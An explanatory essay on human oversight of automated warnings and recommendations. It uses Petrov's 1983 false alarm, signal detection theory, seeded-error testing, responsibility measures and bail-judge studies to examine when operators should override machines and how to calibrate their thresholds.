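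The five reported launches were also weaker evidence of an attack than five independent reports would have been. All five came from the same satellite, which was observing the same clouds and using the same software, so whatever caused the first error could easily cause the rest. Five false reports in a few minutes would be extraordinarily unlikely only if each had an independent cause. The operators who saw no missiles were using that satellite too, which is one reason to give their evidence a factor of only 3.

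Petrov was much less certain than this calculation suggests. He told the BBC that the odds had been 50-50. Together, the evidence of the small attack, the operators, the equipment checks and the computer's rating multiplies the odds of a false warning by 7.5. To end up at 50-50, he would have had to start the night thinking a real attack was 7.5 times as likely as a false warning. More probably, he gave the evidence less weight, or "50-50" was his way of saying that he didn't know. He was also recalling his state of mind 30 years later.

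### What a mistake would have cost

At odds of 100 to 1 against a real attack, rejecting the warning is the better choice unless wrongly rejecting a true warning is more than 100 times as harmful as wrongly passing on a false one. The harm from a wrong rejection is only what the Soviet Union would have lost by learning of the attack later, not all the destruction from the attack, because American missiles would have arrived whatever Petrov reported. If the radars worked, the delay would have been about 15 minutes, or less if another command centre had taken the satellite alarm seriously anyway.

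The harm from wrongly passing on the warning depends on how likely the warning was to lead to war. The BBC describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain. Podvig considers it very unlikely, because the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. The alarm had to go through the command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces before the General Staff could act on it. If the General Staff accepted it, the duty officer would have set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. Podvig thinks that at this stage they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch.

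Several layers of review make an accidental war less likely, but they help less when officers at one layer rely on the assessment from the layer below. If three higher command centres each judged a false warning independently and had a 10% chance of accepting it, all three would accept it one time in 1,000. If each adopted the assessment from below half of the time and judged independently otherwise, all three would accept it about one time in six. Podvig notes that the army's command post forwarded its own assessment along with the information, so a mistaken report from Petrov could have influenced the officers above him.

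The next table shows how much harm a wrong rejection would have to cause before reporting the warning became the better choice. The unit is the harm from one accidental nuclear war.

| Chance that passing on a false warning leads to war | Odds of 1 to 1 that it is false | Odds of 100 to 1 | Odds of 375 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 37.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

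If reporting the attack as real had at least a 1 in 100 chance of causing a war, rejecting the warning was clearly right when the odds that it was false were 100 to 1 or better, since losing 15 minutes of warning could hardly be worse than an accidental nuclear war. At Petrov's own estimate of 50-50, the answer depends on how much those minutes were worth.

If Podvig is right about the Soviet plans, the chance of war was small, and the bottom row seems to weaken the case for rejecting the warning. But the same plans made early warning less valuable. Leaders who intended to wait for explosions before launching had less to gain from another 15 minutes, apart from time to issue the preliminary command and prepare their forces. Accepting a false warning and rejecting a real one would therefore both have done less harm, so Petrov's decision could be correct even if the world was never close to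 war.

How dangerous the incident was remains in dispute. Podvig finds no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to treat the alarm as real or that the General Staff considered acting on it, and concludes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated". In 2000, he and his co-authors had called the incident "all but disastrous", while acknowledging that the launch arrangements of the time were unclear. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically have launched on warning alone, but argues that leaders who knew how unreliable the warnings were would not have taken such a risk. That is a reasonable inference from Soviet planning, but no one can test how frightened leaders would have behaved with a few minutes to decide.

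### Distrust and personal risk

Petrov distrusted the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, much as drivers distrust an alert after a false one. His distrust led him to override the 1983 warning, which was necessary because the warning was false. If the missiles had been real, the same distrust would have delayed the Soviet response. The incident shows that false alerts do not always make oversight worse, but it gives no reason to think that they make people better at recognising true ones.

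Petrov's case also shows why a false-alarm penalty may have little effect when the stakes are very high. If he had rejected a true warning, the first explosions would have followed within minutes, and everyone who could have punished him might have died. Even a severe penalty would have been small compared with the lives at risk. A penalty can still matter if an officer thinks more about his career than about an improbable war, but nothing in Petrov's account suggests that he did.

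Petrov faced a more realistic personal risk if he was right to reject the warning. He told the BBC that nobody would have said a word against him if he had passed it on, so failing to override a false alarm carried no formal penalty. Correctly overriding one could bring an investigation into why he had contradicted the system. An officer who cared only about official punishment would therefore have passed the warning on. Petrov had other reasons to reject it, since an accidental war would have killed millions of people, very possibly including him.

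What happened afterwards is also in dispute. Sobinov remembers that Votintsev came to the command post that night, listened to his report without reproach and later said that Petrov had acted competently. The defence minister set up a commission to investigate under Valentin Varennikov, first deputy chief of the General Staff, with Votintsev and Anatoly Savin as his two deputies. Savin was the system's general designer and had an obvious interest in the commission's conclusions. According to Votintsev, the minister accepted its report without questions or sanctions.

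Forden and colleagues report that Petrov believed the investigators had tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the army had rushed flawed equipment into service. He told the BBC that he received an official reprimand a few days after the incident, for mistakes in the logbook and not for his decision. The mistakes could have been a pretext, or he could have neglected the log while dealing with an apparent nuclear attack. Either way, an officer who heard about the reprimand might reasonably conclude that overriding the system would bring more trouble than accepting its warning.

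PIR Center claims that the army discharged Petrov for disclosing the incident without permission. This is hard to reconcile with his statement to the BBC that he kept silent for ten years. He also left the army in 1984, long before the story appeared in the Russian press in the early 1990s. PIR Center's observation that Petrov gave several different reasons for leaving is better supported.

### What one correct override can show

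Petrov may have had high sensitivity, meaning that he was unusually good at telling a false warning from a real one. Votintsev describes him as deputy head of the department responsible for the system's combat algorithms and programs, so he probably understood its weaknesses better than most duty officers. He told the BBC that the strength and clarity of the alert made him suspicious, because he doubted that a target could have passed 28 or 29 levels of checks under those circumstances.

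Petrov could have made the same decision because he had a low threshold for rejecting warnings, even if he could not tell false ones from true ones. An officer with a d′ of 2 and a neutral threshold would reject 84% of false warnings and 16% of true ones. An officer who ignored the evidence and rejected 84% of all warnings at random would have a d′ of zero. Both would have the same 84% chance of rejecting a false warning, as Petrov did. They would differ only in how they responded to true warnings, and no true warning has ever come.

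Petrov's explanations are some evidence that he weighed the facts, but he gave them publicly only years later, when he already knew the warning was false. According to PIR Center, he said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use information from the operators watching the satellite picture, and in others that their failure to confirm the launch helped him decide. He could have used their information despite the ban, but the inconsistency makes it hard to establish which evidence influenced him.

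Petrov believed that his colleagues, who had purely military educations, would have raised the alarm. An incident in Podvig's paper gives some reason to doubt this. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault automatically ordered about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and officers at all the others recognised the order as a mistake. If they judged it independently, about 97% of the centres correctly overrode the order. But they may have consulted one another, and the error may have been much easier to spot than the one Petrov faced.

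Hardly anyone has heard of those officers, because nothing dramatic followed. In the American false warning of 1979, leaders also rejected the machine's report after checking the raw data from their early-warning satellites, but this was standard procedure and no single person became famous for it. People retell Petrov's story because it combines a frightening alarm, a lone decision and a happy ending. Chatham House, the London policy institute, uses it as a case study in relying on humans as gatekeepers against catastrophe. But a collection of near misses cannot include a gatekeeper who wrongly rejected a warning of a real attack, so famous cases will make human judgement look more reliable than it is. They also leave out most of the routine rejections needed to estimate how often officers get such decisions right.

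## Measuring an operator's threshold and correcting it

Petrov's single decision could not show whether he was good at recognising false warnings or just inclined to reject warnings. A factory has records of thousands of decisions, but the simplest measure, an operator's override rate, doesn't distinguish skill from inclination either.

### Why the override rate is ambiguous

The penalised worker described earlier has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and supervises a robot that goes wrong in 5% of cycles. An expert with a d′ of 4 supervises a better robot, which goes wrong in 2.5% of cycles. The expert faces no penalty and, like the factory, treats a needless stop as one-twentieth as bad as a missed fault.

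| | Penalised worker | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| β | 9.5 | 1.95 |
| Cycles stopped | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Share of stops that were needed | 59% | 62% |
| Faults caught | 45% | 97% |
| Faults missed per 1,000 cycles | 27.5 | 0.8 |

Both workers stop about one cycle in 26. Inspecting every stopped cycle would hardly help a manager tell them apart, because about six in ten of each worker's stops are justified. The workers differ in how many faults they let through, and those faults are the hardest to count.

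*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a field study, reports no significant relationship between how often 62 bail judges overrode an algorithm and how good their decisions were. It also cites research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode a recommendation more often made worse hires. An override rate can therefore be informative in a particular workplace, but only after someone has compared it with outcomes there.

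### Testing operators with seeded errors

A manager can measure d′ and c by adding cases with known answers to an operator's ordinary work. If the factory seeds 100 harmless faults and the worker stops 45 of them, the hit rate is 45%. The false-alarm rate is harder to count directly, because a stopped cycle may never reveal whether it was faulty. But if the manager knows the base rate, p, and the override rate in ordinary cycles, R, the seeded hit rate, H, supplies what is missing:

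F = (R − pH) / (1 − p)

For the penalised worker, F = (0.0385 − 0.05 × 0.45) / 0.95, or about 1.7%. The manager can then calculate that d′ is 2, c is 1.13 and β is 9.5.

These figures also indicate how the worker weighs the costs of the two errors. Dividing β by the odds that the robot is right gives 9.5/19 = 0.5, so the worker behaves as if a needless stop cost half as much as a missed fault. The factory's ratio is 0.05. If the worker adjusts only partly to costs, as most people in experiments do, the gap between the ratio the worker believes and the factory's is even wider.

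Real faults are usually too rare to measure an operator's threshold precisely. A run of 1,000 cycles with a 1% fault rate contains only ten faults, so a measured hit rate of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10), or about 16 percentage points. The true rate could easily be 20% or 80%. If the worker also stops 2% of sound cycles, the standard error of c is about 0.2, as large as the shift among tennis officials after public review began. With 100 seeded faults, the standard error of the hit rate falls to 5 points and that of c to about 0.08.

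Seeding can change the threshold it is meant to measure. Adding 100 test faults to 1,000 cycles raises the fault rate from 1% to 10%. A worker who noticed this and adjusted fully would lower β by a factor of 11, shifting the threshold by 1.2 standard deviations when d′ is 2. Spreading the same 100 faults over 10,000 cycles would reduce the shift to about 0.35. Workers who know about the tests also have a new reason to catch faults, because the log now links each missed test to a person. That may be good for the factory, but the measured threshold isn't the one workers used before testing began.

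Seeded faults must also resemble real ones, because a worker who learns to recognise the tests will score well on them but may still miss real faults. Accidental faults avoid this problem because there is no test to recognise. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline where a software glitch caused a tool to show call workers the wrong risk scores. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, so they had some ability to detect its errors.

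Benk and Miller also used cases with known answers, but they found that AI recommendations lowered people's threshold for reporting a theme, not for overriding the AI. To measure the override threshold, an analyst would have to rescore the answers, counting each rejection of a wrong recommendation as a hit. The AI was right 70% of the time, so each person's ten test trials would include about three wrong recommendations, which is enough for an estimate pooled across people but not for an individual one.

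Their results also suggest that one measurement may not be enough. Participants had ten practice trials with feedback and then ten without. Thresholds fell between the two phases among people who received a bare recommendation and among those who also received explanations and uncertainty cues, but did not fall significantly among people who worked unaided or had only tools for exploring the evidence. A factory that tested its workers only on the day it installed an AI could miss such a change.

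Benk and Miller also report that people with more task knowledge had a higher d′ but did not differ in c, and conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift. That conclusion is too strong, because their participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, and a null result in that group doesn't establish how a radiologist would respond.

### How much the operator contributes

A different way to assess oversight is to ask how much the operator affects what happens. Douer and Meyer measure this with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an operator takes action x with probability p(x), the entropy of the action is

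H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

Here H stands for entropy and not for the hit rate. An operator who chooses two actions equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, and one who always does the same thing has an entropy of 0. The operator's share in the outcome is

share = H(X | Y) / H(X),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the machine's output, Y, is known. The share ranges from 0, for an operator who always follows the machine, to 1, for one whose actions are unrelated to its output.

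*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* compares this measure with real behaviour. Sixty students judged whether simulated products were defective, based on the length of a rectangle. Of the products, 40% were defective. A red or green light showed a machine's classification. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good product and lost two for accepting a defective one. The experimenters controlled the students' sensitivity by changing how much the lengths of good and defective products overlapped.

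| Student's d′ | Machine's d′ | Ideal share | Actual share | Best joint d′ | Actual joint d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The second row is the most troubling. An ideal student with poor evidence and a good machine would contradict the machine in about 1.5% of cases. A share of 46% corresponds to contradicting it in nearly 10% of cases, if students did so equally often after red and green lights. Their joint d′ of 2.0 was lower than the machine's 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light.

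A large share does not prove good oversight, because an operator who tossed a coin and ignored the machine would have a share of 100%. The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, and the share measures only the involvement. A small share is more informative, because it indicates that the outcome would usually be the same without the operator.

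The measure also doesn't suit a stop button. If the robot always proceeds unless someone intervenes, its output never varies and so gives no information about the worker's action. Any worker who ever presses the button therefore has a share of 100%, including the penalised worker who misses more than half of the faults.

### Where the two-curve model breaks down

Signal detection theory requires every cycle to be either faulty or sound, but many faults are matters of degree. Parasuraman and colleagues give an example from air traffic control, where two aircraft at low cruising altitudes are formally in conflict if they are within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. A controller may treat two aircraft 8 miles apart as an urgent problem in busy airspace, yet not worry about two that are 6 miles apart in level flight. A strict count would record the controller's sensible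 decision in the busy airspace as a false alarm.

Their alternative, fuzzy signal detection theory, gives each event a value between 0 and 1 for the degree to which it counts as a signal, and can grade the response in the same way. Suppose a part is misaligned to degree 0.6 and the worker responds with strength 0.8, perhaps by slowing the robot sharply without stopping it. A simple scoring rule counts the overlap of 0.6 as a hit, the excess response of 0.2 as a false alarm, and the remaining 0.2 as a correct rejection. This method would also suit the Greek teachers who raised an unfair mark without fully correcting it. The scale is hard to choose, however. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledge that such choices can look arbitrary, but consider this less serious when a physical measurement such as distance is available.

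The two curves may also have unequal widths, since faults can vary more than normal operation does. Suppose their centres are 2 apart, and the standard deviation is 1 for sound cycles and 1.5 for faulty ones. A worker with a low threshold might stop 84% of faulty cycles and 31% of sound ones, giving an apparent d′ of 1.5. With a high threshold, the same worker might stop 50% of faulty cycles and 2.3% of sound ones, giving a d′ of 2.0. A penalty that only raised the threshold would seem to have made the worker better at telling faulty cycles from sound ones.

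Confidence ratings can reveal this problem. If workers answer "sure" or "not sure" as well as "yes" or "no", each boundary between answers acts as a separate threshold and gives another point on the ROC curve. Plotting z(H) against z(F) gives a straight line with a slope of 1 if the signal and noise curves are equally wide. In this example the slope would be 0.67.

Thresholds and evidence also change over time. If a worker spends half a shift with the day worker's threshold from the first example and half with the night worker's, the combined record has a hit rate of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 6%. The estimated d′ is then about 1.7, although the true d′ was 1.8 throughout. Within a single cycle, the evidence may grow stronger as the arm moves, so waiting can make a worker more certain but may also make the stop too late. The standard counts don't distinguish early stops from late ones.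 Douer and Meyer's model assumes stable conditions and doesn't include timing.

### Lowering a threshold that is too high

Once a manager has established that a threshold is too high, the formula suggests where to intervene. After an alert, a worker who bears a personal cost L for a needless stop and M for a missed fault, and whose organisation punishes a share q of needed stops, has a best threshold of

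β = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [F(alarm) / H(alarm)] × L / (M − qL),

with c = ln β / d′. Without an alarm, the middle factor drops out.

**Judging overrides on the evidence available at the time** lowers L and q. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* opens with the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its systems. The chief executive resigned, and the paper asks whether people should always have to resign when they ignore a warning that turns out to be true. The answer surely depends on how many similar warnings had been false.

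The paper proposes scoring an action by its expected value at the time, U, compared with that of the best available action:

score = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action).

In its example, 20% of cases contain a signal, and the machine's alert raises the probability to about 70%. The operator has seen strong evidence against a signal, which lowers the probability to 8%. Rejecting the alert has an expected value of 7.6 and accepting it −8.4, so the operator rejects it. There was a signal, and missing it costs 20 points, but the decision to reject still receives the maximum score of 1.

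The score for accepting is practically zero, but it depends on the units used for the payoffs. If the same payoffs were expressed in tens of points, accepting would score about 0.2. An organisation could avoid this dependence on units by asking only which action had the higher expected value. It would also need a record of what the operator saw at the time, since reviewers who know the outcome tend to judge the same reasoning more harshly when the outcome was bad.

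Under such a rule, the factory could keep its penalty of 45 but apply it only to stops made when the probability of a fault was below 4.8%, its own threshold. A worker who followed that threshold would never incur the penalty, so β would return to 0.95 and the worker would again catch 85% of the faults. If reviewers wrongly penalised one needless stop in ten, the expected penalty would be 4.5, β would be 1.8 and the worker would catch 76%. The paper provides a method for judging individual decisions but doesn't test whether operators who expect such a review override more readily.

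**Disclosing error rates** can change both L and the operator's estimate of the alarm's reliability. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had dismissed a correct flag when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false. Knowing the true rate would also help an operator who overestimates false alerts. If a penalised worker with a d′ of 2 believed that the robot's alarm went off in 10% of fault-free cycles, when the true rate was 1%, learning the true rate would raise the share of faults the worker stopped after an alert from 57% to 91%.

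Giving operators figures about the machine may not be enough. The students who sorted rectangles rated the better machine's ability at 5.4 out of 7 and the other's at 3.9, so they had noticed the difference. But students with a d′ of 1 rated their own ability at 4.5, not far below the 5.3 that students with a d′ of 2.3 gave themselves. The students gave the better machine too little weight even though they saw the result of every trial. Operators may also need to know their own error rates, which seeded tests can measure.

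**Graded alerts** change F(alarm)/H(alarm) by separating strong warnings from weak ones. The factory's alarm catches 95% of faults but also goes off in 10% of fault-free cycles, and 1% of all cycles are faulty. Without changing its sensors, the factory could show a red light when their evidence is strong and an amber light when it is weaker.

| Alert | Faults that trigger it | Sound cycles that trigger it | Probability of a fault |
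|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | 95% | 10% | 9% |
| Red | 73% | 1% | 42% |
| Amber | 22% | 9% | 2.5% |

A penalised worker who cannot see the robot stops it only if the probability of a fault is at least 33%. Such a worker ignores the single alarm but would respond to every red light and catch 73% of the faults. An unpenalised worker would also benefit, since stopping only for red lights would cost the factory about 3,240 per 10,000 cycles, compared with 5,450 for responding to every alert from the single alarm.

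These gains follow from the arithmetic if workers understand the lights, but Benk and Miller's experiment gives some reason for caution. The group that received explanations and uncertainty cues with its recommendations had the largest fall in threshold, 0.34, but no significant gain in sensitivity. The experiment did not separate the cues from the explanations, so it can't show which had the effect.

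**Withholding uncertain recommendations** removes the extra penalty a judge faces for contradicting an algorithm when its advice is least useful. McLaughlin and Spiess propose having the algorithm return "don't know" in these cases, which also tells the judge that the risk is intermediate.

To measure the benefit, we can extend their example, in which a judge and an algorithm each see one number between 0 and 1. Suppose the algorithm recommends release when its number is in the lowest third, recommends jail when it is in the highest third, and otherwise makes no recommendation. With the costs used earlier, society's losses per 1,000 defendants are as follows.

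| | Always recommends | Silent in the middle third |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no penalty | 188 | 125 |
| Judge with a penalty of 4 for mistakes against advice | 266 | 160 |

Silence reduces the loss by a third for the judge with no penalty and by 40% for the penalised judge. This agrees with McLaughlin and Spiess's finding that "don't know" can help relatively more when recommendations alter the judge's preferences. The benefit is smaller if the judge doesn't realise what silence means. A penalised judge who treated it as no information would cause a loss of about 201, still below 266.

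If the algorithm normally gives a detailed risk score, withholding it also deprives the judge of useful information. McLaughlin and Spiess argue that withholding the least informative scores can still improve decisions overall, because the judge makes better use of private information in those cases. This result is theoretical and depends on the judge having useful private information.

Giving the operator better evidence raises d′. For the penalised worker, raising d′ from 2 to 3 would increase the share of faults caught by nearly as much as removing the penalty.

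In Benk and Miller's study, participants who had exploration tools but no recommendation improved their d′ more than any other group between the two phases. Overall, d′ did not differ significantly between the groups, so this improvement is promising but does not yet show that such tools work better. Examining the evidence also took time. These participants spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

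### When more overriding does harm

All of these remedies except better evidence work mainly by making people more willing to override, which is harmful if they can't tell when the machine is wrong. Bail decisions provide the best evidence of this danger. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined 37,855 cases from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

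The method separates sensitivity from the threshold in much the same way as signal detection theory. For each judge, the researchers compared the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again with the share that would have done so if the algorithm had released equally many people. Because the number released was the same, a judge could do better or worse than the algorithm only by choosing different defendants, not by being more lenient or stricter. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants from differences between judges, who received cases almost at random.

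*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* estimates that 69% of all the judges did worse than releasing people at random, with a standard error of 14 points. These judges are among the 90% who did worse than the algorithm. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. A judge's relative performance in one half of their cases predicted their performance in the other half, so luck does not explain the differences between judges.

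Adjusting the threshold can't fix such decisions. If d′ is zero, the best policy is either to always override or to never override. The table shows what happens at higher sensitivities when 5% of a machine's decisions are wrong and both kinds of error are equally bad.

| Operator's d′ | Errors per 1,000 if the operator never overrides | With the best threshold | With a neutral threshold (c = 0) |
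|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 401 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 159 |
| 4 | 50 | 8 | 23 |

An operator with a d′ of 0.5 has almost nothing to contribute here, and encouraging that operator to speak up would multiply the errors by eight. When a missed fault costs 20 times as much as a needless stop, as in the factory, even an operator with a d′ of 1 is worth having. The sensitivity an operator needs therefore depends on the costs and the base rate. Gaube and colleagues make the related point that the most demanding form of oversight must reduce both the AI's errors and those people introduce.

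The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so banning overrides would also make some decisions worse. Both groups of judges used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the more skilled judges gave greater weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled gave greater weight to demographic factors such as race. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang suggest that training judges to focus on the most relevant factors might improve their decisions, but they did not test this.

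An organisation that wants to let only its best judges override may struggle to identify them. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to do this reliably, even with an average of hundreds of cases each. Seeded tests could help in a hospital, which can reuse old scans with an established diagnosis, but a court doesn't know what the defendants it detained would have done if released.
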